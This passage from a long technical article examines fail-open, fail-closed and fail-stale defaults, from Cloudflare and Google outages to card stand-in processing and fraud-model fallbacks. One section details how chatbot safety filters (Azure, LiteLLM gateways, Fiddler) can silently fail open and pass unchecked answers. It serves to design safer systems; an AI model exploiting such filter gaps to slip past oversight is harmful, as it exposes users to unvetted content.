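The on-and-off pattern delayed the diagnosis. An internal fault doesn't usually clear up by itself and return, so the engineers first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down at the same time, which strengthened their suspicion.

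If each server had rejected the oversized file and kept the one it already had, that file would have been about five minutes old at the start and a little over three hours old by 14:30. The model would have missed three hours of updates. Engineers fixed the problem by installing an earlier file, so Cloudflare did eventually fail stale, but only after they had found the cause.

### Two defaults that nobody chose

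At the time, Cloudflare was moving its customers to a newer proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites. The old and new proxies responded differently to the bad file.

The newer proxy crashed and returned an error page for any request that depended on the bot module, so in effect it failed closed. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. According to Prince, customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing, while those with rules to block bots would have blocked large numbers of people.

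Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1, for a request that almost certainly came from a program, to 99, for one that almost certainly came from a person. A score of 0 means "not computed", and the page warns that it does not indicate that a request is safe or human. Zeros are also common on ordinary days. Cloudflare's *Bot Management skips* lists several kinds of request that never get a score, such as instructions to delete stored copies of a web page.

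A typical customer rule doesn't distinguish a missing score from a low one. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*, a page of suggested rules, recommends in both its current and an earlier version blocking a request to a browser page if its score is below 30 and it doesn't come from a known good bot. A missing score counts as zero, so the rule blocks the request. Because lower scores are stronger evidence of a bot, a score of zero ranks a request the model never examined as more suspicious than one Cloudflare has identified as definitely automated.

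Other rules on the page have the opposite effect:

| Suggested rule | What happens to a score of 0 |
|---|---|
| Block scores below 30 | blocked |
| Block a score of exactly 1 | not blocked |
| Challenge scores from 2 to 29 | not challenged |
| Block scores below 2 from a particular mobile app | blocked |

The first rule covers the same valid scores as the second and third together, though it is stricter with those from 2 to 29. The rules differ much more when the score is missing, because "below 30" fails closed, while "exactly 1" and "2 to 29" fail open. Probably few customers realise that they are choosing a default action when they write these rules.

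A customer can avoid the problem by blocking scores from 1 to 29 and writing a separate rule for zero. Using an empty value instead of zero would not be enough, because programming languages treat empty values differently. In JavaScript, `null < 30` is true, so a rule that blocks scores below 30 would still block the request. A SQL query would leave the request out of the results, and a Lua program would stop with an error. It is safer to send a separate field that records whether the model scored the request, and to have every rule check that field first.

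Many customers could not have corrected their rules during the outage because the control panel's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was also down. Only customers who had already logged in, or whose software had its own access key, could still make changes.

### How to know that a version is good

Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December, before it had finished the repairs from the first. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the second outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28% of the company's web traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) compares its length with that of the November outage, which lasted about 190 minutes, from 11:20 to 14:30.

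The December outage came from a bug in Cloudflare's older proxy, not from a model. Engineers were increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a setting that reaches every server within seconds. The switch correctly skipped the tool's rules, but the older proxy then tried to read their results, found nothing and returned errors. The newer proxy, the one that had crashed in November, did not have this bug.

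A format check would not have prevented this, because the new setting was valid and the fault appeared only when servers acted on it. To call a version "known to work", an operator therefore needs evidence from real use, such as an hour on a small share of traffic without a rise in errors.

Format checks can also be too weak. If the November file had contained each of the 60 features twice, it would have had 120 entries and stayed under the limit of 200. The servers would have loaded it, with unknown effects on the scores. A check for repeated names would have rejected it, and so would a comparison of the new file's scores with the old file's on a set of sample requests.

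### Cloudflare's repairs

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published on 19 December, identifies two interfaces where the company could have contained the November failure. The first was the code that read the feature file. It should have used validated defaults instead of crashing, and the model would at worst have lost its most recent tuning. The second was the connection between the proxy and the bot module. When the module failed, the proxy should have let traffic pass with what Cloudflare calls "a passable classification".

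The first measure keeps the model running on older settings. The second helps when the model cannot run at all, for example because of a fault in the module's own code that an earlier file would not fix.

In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. Its systems now fail stale where they can, and otherwise fail open or closed depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. A server that receives an unreadable Bot Management file keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through if the old one is missing.

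The company also built Snapstone, a system that releases a new configuration in stages, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. It can handle data files like the one in November and on/off settings like the one in December. Fail stale protects only against faults that a server can detect when it receives an update, but Snapstone also catches faults that appear later, while most servers are still on the old version.

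Releasing updates in stages means that the last servers to get each file run on slightly old data every day, not only during an outage. Prince had called it critical to send out the feature file frequently and quickly, because attackers change their tactics quickly. Cloudflare still accepted the delay, arguing in its December plan that near-instant changes are rarely necessary.

On 7 April 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare staff practised using emergency routes to the company's internal tools in a drill, because its security systems had kept engineers from reaching those tools during both outages. The drill tested whether people could carry out a repair. Testing whether the bot module falls back to its old file requires deliberately giving it a bad one, a method called fault injection. Cloudflare's account describes a review of failure modes but no such test.

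### Unscored traffic or no traffic

Cloudflare calls letting traffic through "a much better outcome than downtime". The expected-loss rule supports this for an ordinary web page, because an unwanted bot may copy some text or slow the site a little, while an error page turns away every visitor. If only the bot score is missing, the proxy can still apply its other security rules.

Some customers made the same choice themselves during the November outage. ThousandEyes observed them redirecting visitors to their own servers, starting at around 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. The social network X did so at about 13:40. These sites were reachable again, but without Cloudflare's bot protection or the copies of their pages that it stored close to visitors. The network delay between Tokyo and X rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Some customers stayed off Cloudflare for 24 hours or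 longer.

This shows that some site owners preferred an unprotected site to an unavailable one, but ThousandEyes gives no count, so we can't tell whether most did. Owners who feared an attack had more reason to wait. The workaround removed all of Cloudflare's protection, whereas Cloudflare's new default removes only the bot score. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies that made such changes, including who approved them and whether anyone planned to reverse them.

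Unscored traffic can do serious harm to a customer under attack. Suppose criminals try 100,000 stolen passwords an hour on a shop's login page, and 0.5% of them work. If the shop's bot rule normally stops 98% of the attempts, the criminals get into 10 accounts an hour. Without scores, they get into 500 an hour, or nearly 1,600 in a 190-minute outage. The shop would probably rather close its login page for three hours and keep the rest of the site open. If the service kept scoring traffic with a three-hour-old feature file, the shop might not have to close anything.

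Cloudflare customers can already set different rules for different pages. *Custom rules* gives an example that blocks requests with scores below 30 only on a login page. After the December outage, Cloudflare said that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed, but its May account does not mention this option.

A customer's rule can also reverse Cloudflare's default. Cloudflare's documentation still defined a score of zero as "not computed" in August 2026. If Cloudflare lets an unscored request through with that zero, a rule that blocks scores below 30 will block it. Giving unscored requests a score such as 50 would get them past the rule, but the shop's login page would then treat unscored requests from password thieves as probably human. No single substitute score suits both the login page and the public pages, so the customer's rules need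 a way to identify requests with no score.

### Google's crashed policy check

Google had a similar outage on 12 June 2025, which also did not involve a trained model. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. On 29 May, engineers added a new quota check whose code could not handle missing values. The gradual release did not reveal this flaw because no policy used the check yet.

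At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control, the program that approves requests from outside, read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted, read them again and crashed again. Outside requests failed because it was down. Infrastructure that customers were already renting was not affected (Google, 2025).

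Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and manually made the new check fail open by switching it off everywhere within 40 minutes. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region, where the restarting copies of Service Control all read the policy database at once and overloaded it. The copies lacked the randomised exponential backoff that Google recommends.

Service Control could not tolerate a failure in one of its own checks, although Google had already asked outside software to tolerate the loss of Service Control. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a server that cannot reach Service Control can either fail open or fail closed. For quota checks, Google Cloud requires callers to fail open after server errors, and it may send such errors deliberately so that callers don't come to depend on the check.

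Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open. Failing open is sensible for quotas, because the worst result is usually that a customer uses too much for an hour, but it would be dangerous for authorisation, because it could let a stranger read private files. It is unclear from the report whether the promise covers both. The last good policy would be a better default for authorisation, since most people who had access an hour ago should still have it.

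### Permissions that someone has revoked

A saved access decision can be wrong for people whose access has just been removed. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for Service Control's main check, callers should reuse a result for 60 seconds if feasible, and for "much longer" if the server returns errors. Policy changes also take about 60 seconds to spread. If an administrator revokes an employee's access at noon, the employee might therefore keep it until about 12:02 on a normal day. During a three-hour outage, the employee might keep it until mid-afternoon, because the page gives no upper limit on reuse.

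Cloudflare's November outage created a similar risk. Its Access product controls who can log in to a company's internal software. During the outage, new logins failed, but people who were already logged in stayed in. Changes to the access settings also failed or spread very slowly. Keeping sessions open helped the people already logged in, but an administrator might have been unable to lock out an intruder who was among them.

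Using old permissions is safer if the service handles removals separately from additions. A list of revoked users is usually short, so a company can send it by a separate route and check it even when the main permission system is down. The service can also limit what a stale permission allows, for example by letting staff read documents during an outage but not transfer money or create new users.

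### Setting an expiry limit

An expiry limit is the maximum age at which a service may still use data or a model. The right limit depends on whether the method or the input is old. When Cloudflare scores a new request with yesterday's feature file, the method is old but the request is current. A robot that uses an old camera image to decide whether to move its arm has outdated information about its surroundings, which even a perfect model could not correct.

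An engineer can often calculate how long old sensor data stay usable. If a quantity changes by at most v per second and the decision stays safe as long as the error is below m, the data are usable for m / v seconds. Suppose the robot's arm keeps half a metre more distance from people than it needs to stop. A person walking toward it at 1.6 metres per second covers that extra half metre in about 0.3 seconds. If the camera sends nothing new for longer than that, the robot should stop relying on the last image.

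A model's limit is harder to set because nobody knows how fast the model will get worse. The limit also depends on what the service would do without the model. For the $50 payments in the last section, allowing and refusing cost the same when one payment in six is fraudulent. A stale fraud model is better than failing open as long as more than one in six of the payments it flags is fraudulent. At the European bank, 71% of flagged payments are fraudulent, so the model could get much worse before the bank would do better to ignore it. That estimate fails if thieves find a trick that the old model misses. The model may still be better than nothing, but the bank can no longer assume that its fraud losses are near their usual level.

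An attacker may also be able to keep a service on old data by blocking its updates. Firefox's stored list of revoked certificates, for instance, protects users only as long as new versions arrive. If the data never expires, the attacker can wait until the old version is useless. Setting a limit after which the service refuses all requests lets the attacker cause an outage instead, by blocking updates until the limit passes.

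A service that fails stale needs an alarm well before the limit, because it otherwise looks healthy. If Cloudflare's servers had silently rejected every bad file in November, websites would have stayed up, and the engineers might not have noticed for days that the model was no longer getting updates. The alarm should measure the age of the version in use, because a count of rejected files would stay at zero if the program that builds the files stopped producing any.

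The limit also has to be longer than a repair could plausibly take. If Cloudflare's servers had kept a good file from 11:15 and dropped it after three hours, they would all have lost it at 14:15, 15 minutes before the repair was complete. An operator can let a named engineer extend the limit after checking for signs of an attack. Extending it would have been reasonable for most websites that afternoon, but nobody should be able to extend it for the robot's camera.

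## Should an AI system keep answering when its safety filter fails?

Cloudflare lets web requests through when its bot-detection module can't run. Chatbot operators face a similar decision because the safety filter that checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs is usually a separate model, which can fail while the chatbot still works. The operator then has an answer but doesn't know whether it is safe to show. Filter vendors have chosen opposite defaults for this situation.

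### Where the filter sits

A filter can check the user's message before the chatbot's model receives it or while the model is working on it, or it can check the model's answer afterwards. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* documents all three positions. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes an application's requests to language models from different companies, and operators can attach filters from many vendors to it.

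Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them, so users most notice the wait for the first words. Suppose a check takes 0.3 seconds, and the model produces its first words after 0.5 seconds and its last after 6 seconds.

| Position of the filter | Wait for a complete answer | Wait for the first streamed words | Can it keep a bad answer from the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
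| Before the model | 6.3 s | 0.8 s | yes, judging by the message alone |
| Beside the model | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | yes, judging by the message alone |
| After the model, holding the whole answer | 6.3 s | 6.3 s | yes |
| After the model, in one-second chunks | – | 1.8 s | yes, from the first bad chunk |
| After the user has the answer | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | no |

A filter that runs at the same time as the model adds no wait here because it finishes first. But it can't reliably edit the message, for example to remove a phone number, since the model may already have received the original. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the gateway doesn't cancel the model's work if the filter blocks the message, so the operator still pays for an answer that nobody sees.

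Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to filter streamed answers in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for access to OpenAI's models. By default, Azure checks each chunk of text before releasing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar default for Amazon Bedrock. Azure customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which shows text immediately while checking it. If the text breaks the rules, the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. Microsoft suggests the asynchronous filter for internal programming tools and writing assistants whose software can remove text from the screen, and the default for public chatbots in regulated industries.

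An operator can't make a filter fail closed if the filter runs after the user has read the answer. In LiteLLM, this applies to streamed answers when the operator writes a custom filter that runs after the model. For some built-in filters, LiteLLM holds the whole answer until the check is complete.

AI agents need more checks than chatbots because they also use tools, such as an email program. Microsoft offers filters for the user's message, the final answer, and whatever an agent sends to or receives from a tool. An agent that makes ten tool calls could therefore need 22 checks. If each check fails independently one time in 1,000, at least one will fail in about 2.2% of tasks.

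### An unfiltered answer with status 200

Azure OpenAI fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The reply has the HTTP success status, 200, and the only sign of the failure is an error object in the `content_filter_results` field. Microsoft's newer overview, which calls the filters guardrails, doesn't cover this case.

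| What happened | HTTP status | `finish_reason` | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer passed the filter | 200 | `stop` or `length` | none |
| The filter blocked the user's message | 400 | none | an error with the code `content_filter` |
| The filter blocked the answer | 200 | `content_filter` | none needed |
| The filter did not check the answer | 200 | `stop` or `length` | an error object in `content_filter_results` |

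A developer might write the following code:

```
reply = ask_model(message)
if reply.status == 200:
    show(reply.text)
else:
    show("Sorry, I can't answer that.")
```

If the developer tests this code with a forbidden message, Azure returns a 400, the apology appears, and the filter seems to work. During a filter outage, the same code shows unfiltered answers as if they had passed. Checking `finish_reason` as well would catch a blocked answer but not an unchecked one, so Microsoft advises customers to check for the error object too.

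A program that looks for a filter error only where Microsoft documents it may miss the error. In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, henry_coding101 (2025) posted an Azure reply with the error object in a field called `content_filter_result`. The documented field, `content_filter_results`, was present but empty, and `finish_reason` was `stop`. The filter had checked the user's message normally, so only its check of the answer failed. This is a single report, and nobody in the discussion established the cause.

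It is safer to require evidence that the filter ran, such as a verdict in every category, than to look for an error. The customer first has to turn on these verdicts, which Microsoft calls annotations, because an empty field can also mean they are off.

Azure's default has the advantage of letting customers decide whether to show an unfiltered answer. They can read the error object and withhold the answer, but they couldn't show one that Azure never sent. However, customers who don't know about the error object fail open without realizing it. If Azure instead returned an error and let customers opt in to unfiltered answers, they would discover the problem during the first outage.

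### Defaults in one gateway

LiteLLM has a page for each filter it supports. The table uses the pages for Cygnal, PANW Prisma AIRS, PromptGuard, XecGuard and Vigil Guard.

| Filter | Default when the check fails | Default setting | Default timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan Cygnal | lets the request through | `fail_open: true` | 30 seconds |
| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS | blocks it | `fallback_on_error: "block"` | 10 seconds |
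| PromptGuard | blocks it | `block_on_error: true` | not stated |
| XecGuard | blocks it | `block_on_error: true` | not stated |
| Vigil Guard | blocks it | `unreachable_fallback: fail_closed` | not stated |

Operators can reverse all five defaults, but the table doesn't show how many do. The names of the settings are easy to mix up, because `true` makes Cygnal fail open but makes PromptGuard and XecGuard fail closed.

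Cygnal's long timeout works poorly with failing open. In the configuration LiteLLM recommends, Cygnal checks both the user's message and the model's answer. If Cygnal hangs, a user could wait 30 seconds before the model starts and another 30 after it finishes, and then receive an unchecked answer. With a shorter timeout or a circuit breaker, the user would get the same answer much sooner.

LiteLLM also treats a check by the Cygnal filter as failed if the score isn't a number from 0 to 1. For the Prisma AIRS filter, it distinguishes between temporary and lasting faults. If the operator has set the filter to fail open, LiteLLM lets requests through after a timeout or a network error, but still blocks them if the filter rejects the operator's access key. This distinction is sensible because a network error usually goes away by itself, while a wrong key would leave the chatbot unfiltered until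 somebody noticed.

These defaults apply only if the filter runs. PromptGuard, XecGuard and Vigil Guard check only the requests that name them, unless the operator turns on a setting called `default_on`. If the operator forgets to, answers can go unchecked even without an outage.

### Fiddler's two switches

Fiddler sells a filter that looks for personal data and for secrets such as passwords. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes two settings for failures. The first, `unreachable_fallback`, applies when LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler, and by default it blocks the request. The second, `failure_mode`, applies when LiteLLM reaches Fiddler but Fiddler's detection model crashes or takes too long, and by default it lets the request through. An operator who knows only about the first setting would wrongly conclude that the filter fails closed.

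LiteLLM can't detect the second kind of failure, because Fiddler still replies with status 200. Under the default setting, Fiddler also returns the action `NONE`, as it does when it has checked a text and found nothing. The gateway therefore can't distinguish an unchecked text from a clean one, although Fiddler logs the failure on its side. Cloudflare's bot score of 0, by contrast, was outside the valid range.

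Fiddler says it keeps the open default for compatibility with older installations, and it recommends `closed` where security matters. Its sample configuration sets `failure_mode: closed`, so a system that uses the whole sample fails closed in both cases. If the operator leaves out that line, the open default applies.

### What browsers learned from ignoring failed checks

One objection to failing open is that the filter then protects users only while it is up. Web browsers failed open for years when checking for revoked certificates. If a check could not be completed, they ignored the failure, even though attackers could usually block the check. On ImperialViolet, Langley compared these checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, which is worthless even if it works 99% of the time.

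Users had little chance of noticing that a revocation check had failed. For ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), Langley made every check return an error and tried several browsers. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari showed no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 on Windows only removed the mark it normally showed for a stricter type of certificate. Chrome 12 on Windows displayed a small warning, which Langley suspected many people would ignore.

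Rejecting certificates after a failed check wasn't practical either, partly because checks often failed. A comment on Mozilla's bug tracker put the failure rate at about 10%.

Websites could use a feature called Must Staple to tell browsers to refuse a connection unless the site itself supplied recent proof that its certificate was still valid. According to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, the certificate authority dropped the feature because few browsers had adopted it and popular web servers handled the proofs in ways that risked downtime. The security researcher Helme adds in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that site owners disliked depending on a checking service they didn't control.

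The software company GRC defended the live checks, arguing that a browser might have stored a list of revocations before an attack and would then be safe. Langley replied in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that browsers mostly asked about one certificate at a time, so they usually had no list. He added that GRC's argument actually supported stored lists, but he doubted that a complete list was worth its size, which he estimated at 39 megabytes and perhaps 300 within five years. By 2025, Mozilla had found a way to send Firefox all four million revocations in about 0.3 megabytes a day. This also made browsing faster, since a live check had typically delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds.

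The history of revocation checking in browsers supports the objection to failing open where an attacker controls whether the check gets an answer. A chatbot's user doesn't normally control the connection between the operator and its filter. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) makes a similar exception for signed programs. Someone who can email a malicious program to a victim often can't intercept the victim's internet traffic, so even a check that fails open makes the attack harder.

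Safety filters are usually closer to that exception. A filter that stops 95% of harmful answers when it runs, and fails at random one time in 1,000, stops 94.9% overall. The objection is stronger in a long outage that people know about, because some will take advantage of it, as they did with the benefit cards in Louisiana.

### What blocking costs

A chatbot that blocks every answer when its filter fails works only while both the model and the filter are up. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the chatbot's expected downtime in a 30-day month rises from 43 minutes to about 86.

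Whether an AI system should keep answering when its safety filter fails depends on what the filter would have stopped. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests during a one-hour filter outage, and 1,000 of them ask for something harmful. The model's training leads it to refuse 900 of those, and the filter would normally stop 90 of the other 100. If the system fails open and keeps answering, it gives 90 more harmful answers than usual. Failing closed prevents those answers but also leaves 999,000 ordinary requests unanswered, or about 11,000 for each of the 90.

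Withholding every answer while the filter is down is a bad choice if the harmful answers are insults, but it could be a good one if a few of them would help somebody make a weapon. Microsoft's filter covers problems as different as encouragement of self-harm and copied song lyrics. An outage can stop all these checks at once, even though they call for different defaults.

### Between answering and blocking

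An operator can keep a small filter on its own servers for when the main one fails. Firefox's stored list is a similar backup, but it only looks up known certificates, while a small filter has to judge text it has never seen. The small filter will probably make more mistakes than the main one, and like any fallback model it needs its own test. It should also share as little as possible with the main filter. The Azure user who reported the misplaced error had added a list of forbidden words, which blocked messages but had no effect on the answer, because Azure hadn't checked the answer at all.

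The operator can also block only high-risk uses. A chatbot could continue to answer in text but lose its ability to send emails or payments until the filter recovers. Similarly, for one kind of incomplete scan, Fiddler always blocks instructions to a tool but applies the `failure_mode` setting to ordinary text. This approach requires the operator to recognise high-risk uses without the filter. That is easy for tools and for products such as a children's homework helper, but much harder for a general chatbot, where the risk depends on what the user asks.

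If the filter checks both the message and the answer, the operator can set a different default for each check. It could let a message through unchecked as long as the filter later approves the answer. Releasing an unchecked answer to an approved message is riskier, because a harmless-looking question can produce a harmful answer. Separate defaults help with brief faults, but not when the filter is down for both checks.

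Delaying the answer avoids showing unchecked text and gives the filter time to recover. The model has already generated the answer, so the operator only has to store it and try the filter again. Someone chatting may wait five seconds, while an agent that prepares a report overnight can wait an hour with almost no downside. The operator still needs a default action in case the filter hasn't recovered by the end of the wait.

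Finally, the operator can show the answer and mark it in its records for a later check. If Prisma AIRS is set to fail open, the LiteLLM gateway adds the label `unscanned` to the reply, and for Cygnal it logs the status `guardrail_failed_to_respond`. The operator must keep its own copy of the text, since providers such as Microsoft don't store messages or answers for filtering. A later check can't undo what a user has read, but the operator can use it to find accounts to suspend and users to warn. The operator can also use it to estimate how many answers in an outage are harmful, which it needs to know to choose the default for the next outage.

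Labeling the answer as unchecked is a much weaker safeguard. The label may help someone who is about to rely on medical advice, but a person who wanted a harmful answer will ignore it.

Combining these measures makes sense for a general chatbot. The operator can disable the risky tools as soon as the filter fails, hold answers for a few seconds, and then switch to the small local filter. If that fails too, the operator can reasonably show the answer and mark it for review if the main worry is rude language, but should block it if the filter is there to stop help with weapons.

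## Can a simpler model or a fixed rule decide instead?

A simpler model or a fixed rule can replace the main model if it doesn't depend on whatever has failed, answers in the time left, and makes mistakes that do less harm than allowing or refusing every case would. One example of a fallback model is a small filter on a chatbot operator's own servers. Trustly, a payment company that scores bank transfers for fraud, has built several layers of fallbacks.

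### Trustly's three steps

Trustly first falls back on versions of its fraud model that each leave out one group of data. Polleti and colleagues consider this more predictable than training one model to handle missing data. Trustly can measure a fallback version's accuracy in advance, but not how badly a model will do when it loses data it relies on. Those measurements may still overstate accuracy if thieves are more active while a bank's data is missing.

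If the data is available but the model is late or unreachable, the service can retry the main model or call another version. It chooses for each payment based on the payment's details, the chance of another failure and the extra time a retry would take.

The last step is the small model inside the payment application, which uses fewer inputs and so needs little memory.

### How many spare models?

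Several groups of data can fail at once. Suppose a fraud model uses bank data (A), device data (B) and the customer's payment history (C). To have the best possible model for every failure, a service needs six versions, one each for AB, AC, BC, A, B and C.

The maximum number of fallback models for N groups is 2ᴺ − 2. Each group is either present or missing, which gives 2ᴺ combinations, but the main model already covers the full set, and the empty set provides no input. Polleti and colleagues incorrectly give the maximum as N factorial (N!), which matches the correct formula when N is 3 because both equal six.

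| Groups of data | Possible fallback models (2ᴺ − 2) | N! |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 3,628,800 |

The number of models needed affects whether a company should cover every failure. Thirty may be manageable if software trains and tests them automatically, but 120 probably aren't worth the effort.

A company can also use fewer models. N models that each use a single group of data cover every failure that leaves at least one group working, although each ignores any other available data. Polleti and colleagues recommend testing the candidates and dropping those that add nothing. If the model that uses only C is as accurate as the one that uses B and C, the company should keep the C model because it also works when B is missing.

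Trustly's spare versions each leave out one group, so they work only when a single group is missing. If groups A and B are both missing, the version trained without A still needs B. The paper doesn't explain what the service does then.

### Fitting a fallback into 300 milliseconds

Polleti and colleagues give the example of a service that must reply within 300 milliseconds and waits up to 100 milliseconds for each call. If it tries the main model three times and every call times out, no time remains for a fallback.

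The service could stop after two tries and keep the last 100 milliseconds for a spare model on another server. A small model inside the application might need only a few milliseconds.

The service could also run the spare models alongside the main one, so that their scores are ready if the main model fails. This wastes a lot of computing, because nearly all of the spare scores are discarded. With three spare models, every payment needs four model runs instead of one. Polleti and colleagues therefore suggest running spare models in parallel only where a mistake would be expensive, such as for large payments. If only the largest 5% of payments use the three spare models, the average is 1.15 model runs per payment.

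### How much accuracy Trustly loses

Polleti and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a payment usually raises recall and reduces precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect model and, for random scores, roughly the share of all payments that are fraudulent.

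The worst of the versions trained without a data group lost about 9.09% of this area compared with the main model, and the model built into the application lost 58.06%. The paper doesn't specify whether these losses are relative or in percentage points. If the main model's area were 0.80, the built-in model's would be about 0.34 if the loss is relative and 0.22 if it is in points. Both are far better than random scores, which would have an area of about 0.0008 at a bank where 0.08% of payments are fraudulent.

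The area under the curve still doesn't show whether a fallback is better than allowing or refusing every payment. It summarises performance across all thresholds, but the operator needs to know how many frauds the fallback misses and how many good payments it refuses at the one the service uses. The fallback in the earlier example was the cheapest option only for payments between about $80 and $3,900.

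Fewer than one in ten million (0.00001%) of Trustly's payments reach the built-in model. Trustly analyses millions of payments a month. If it analysed ten million, at most 12 payments a year would reach the built-in model, which is about three seconds of traffic. A one-minute failure of all the other models would send it about 230 payments, which suggests that those models were hardly ever all down at once. Twelve payments a year are far too few to show how accurate the built-in model is in real outages.

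The paper doesn't report how many payments the other fallbacks decided, how often a retry succeeded, or how much fraud the design prevented. It leaves the evaluation of retry settings to future work.

### Models that stand in for a bank

When a card's issuer is late or unreachable, the card network can approve or decline the payment on the issuer's behalf, which is called stand-in processing. According to the Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, the practice is as old as Visa's network, and issuers set the rules for it.

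Fixed rules can be crude. Visa's *Smarter STIP* explains that the rules for stand-in processing, which decides on payments when the card issuer is unavailable, treated all cards with the same issuer number alike, regardless of each customer's history. Visa also thinks issuers made the rules too cautious. They approved 67% of payments, while issuers themselves approve 93% on average. During an eight-hour outage at a Canadian processor in February 2019, stand-in processing declined all 600,000 payments.

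In October 2020, Visa introduced a neural network that predicts what the issuer would have decided. It isn't a fraud model, because most declines have other causes, such as a low balance or a spending limit. Visa trained it on billions of payments that issuers had decided themselves, because payments made during outages were too few and had no reliable record of the right answer.

Visa reports that the model agrees with issuers more than 95% of the time, but even a rule that approved every payment would agree with them about 93% of the time. The table applies Visa's figures to 1,000 payments, of which the issuer would approve 930. It assumes that the model also approves 930, because Visa found that the two approval rates differed by less than one percentage point on average.

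| Who decides | Approved | Approved against the issuer's wishes | Declined against the issuer's wishes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that approves everything | 1,000 | 70 | 0 | 93% |
| The old rules, at best | 670 | 0 | 260 | 74% |
| Visa's model | 930 | 25 | 25 | 95% |

The model clearly matches the issuers' decisions more closely than the old rules did. It refuses 45 of the 70 payments that the issuer would decline, but also 25 that the issuer would accept. Whether that is better than approving everything depends on how much each kind of mistake costs.

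Visa (2020) obtained the 95% figure in a simulation on payments from the last quarter of 2019. Decisions may be harder in a real outage, because people's behaviour can change and the model has to estimate account balances. In an outage at a European bank, the model raised approval rates by more than 30% for purchases without the card present and by 20% for purchases in person. Visa doesn't report how many of the extra approvals the bank later considered mistakes.

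Mastercard offers similar services. It announced an AI feature for stand-in decisions and a way for issuers to share customers' spending limits in advance, which reduces guesswork about balances (Mastercard, 2023). Mastercard's *Payment Resiliency* reports a 20% increase in approval rates for the AI feature but, again, no error rate. It also reports 99.99% uptime for the stand-in service, which still allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year.

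An issuer can't choose to refuse everything. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) generally require issuers to use stand-in processing and to set their limits at or above Mastercard's defaults. This protects customers from overcautious banks. But the issuer is liable for every payment that stand-in processing approves, so Mastercard has less reason than the banks to worry about bad approvals.

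Stand-in decisions are easy to count. Fiserv's *Stand-in Details* lists codes that show who answered each request. For Visa cards, separate codes show whether stand-in processing answered because the request timed out, stand-in processing answered because the issuer was unavailable, or the issuer answered itself.

### When the model is unsure

A fallback can also help while the main model is running. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that Microsoft uses to repair its cloud service. When a physical server stops responding, the model chooses between restarting it and moving its virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent, to another server. It predicts which choice will cause less downtime and gives a range of uncertainty.

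Deoxys falls back to Microsoft's older, handwritten policy when the predicted difference is within 1 unit of zero and the range around it is more than 15 units wide. The units measure time, but Microsoft keeps their size confidential. For example, the older policy decides if the model predicts that moving the machines would save 0.5 units, but the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 10 to a saving of 11. About 2.3% of cases meet both conditions.

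Zhang and colleagues use two measures. Average downtime is the mean time that the virtual machines on a failed server are unavailable. The annual interruption rate is the number of resets per year that automated repairs force for every 100 virtual machines. If 1,000 virtual machines suffer 20 forced resets in 73 days, the rate is 10.

In a four-month comparison, Deoxys had 53% less average downtime and a 49.5% lower interruption rate than the older policy. In a separate randomised test, Deoxys had similar downtime with and without the fallback, but its interruption rate was 18.1% lower with it. A policy that is much worse overall may therefore still be better when the model is unsure.

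There is little evidence for that. Deoxys handled 802 failures in the main comparison, and 2.3% of 802 is about 18. The paper gives neither the size of the separate test nor a margin of error. A single bad repair can lead to repeated interruptions on the same server, so a few cases could have a large effect. But with so few cases, a large effect could also appear by chance.

Deoxys also has a fixed rule that overrides the model. If a server has failed more than ten times in ten days, the software moves its virtual machines elsewhere and flags the server for a human to investigate. The rule changes the model's choice in about 1% of cases. In a later review, Zhang and colleagues found that restarting would have risked uncorrectable errors on more than 96% of those servers.

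A model can be confident and wrong, so a service needs more than the model's own uncertainty to decide when to switch to a fixed rule. *AI-Driven, Timing-Aware Power Optimization* (Sharma, 2026) proposes chip-design software that switches when the model is uncertain and also when the inputs fall outside the range for which engineers calibrated the model. Fixed checks then accept or reject every change, whether it came from the model or the rule. Sharma has not yet reported results with a trained model.

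### Switching while there is still time

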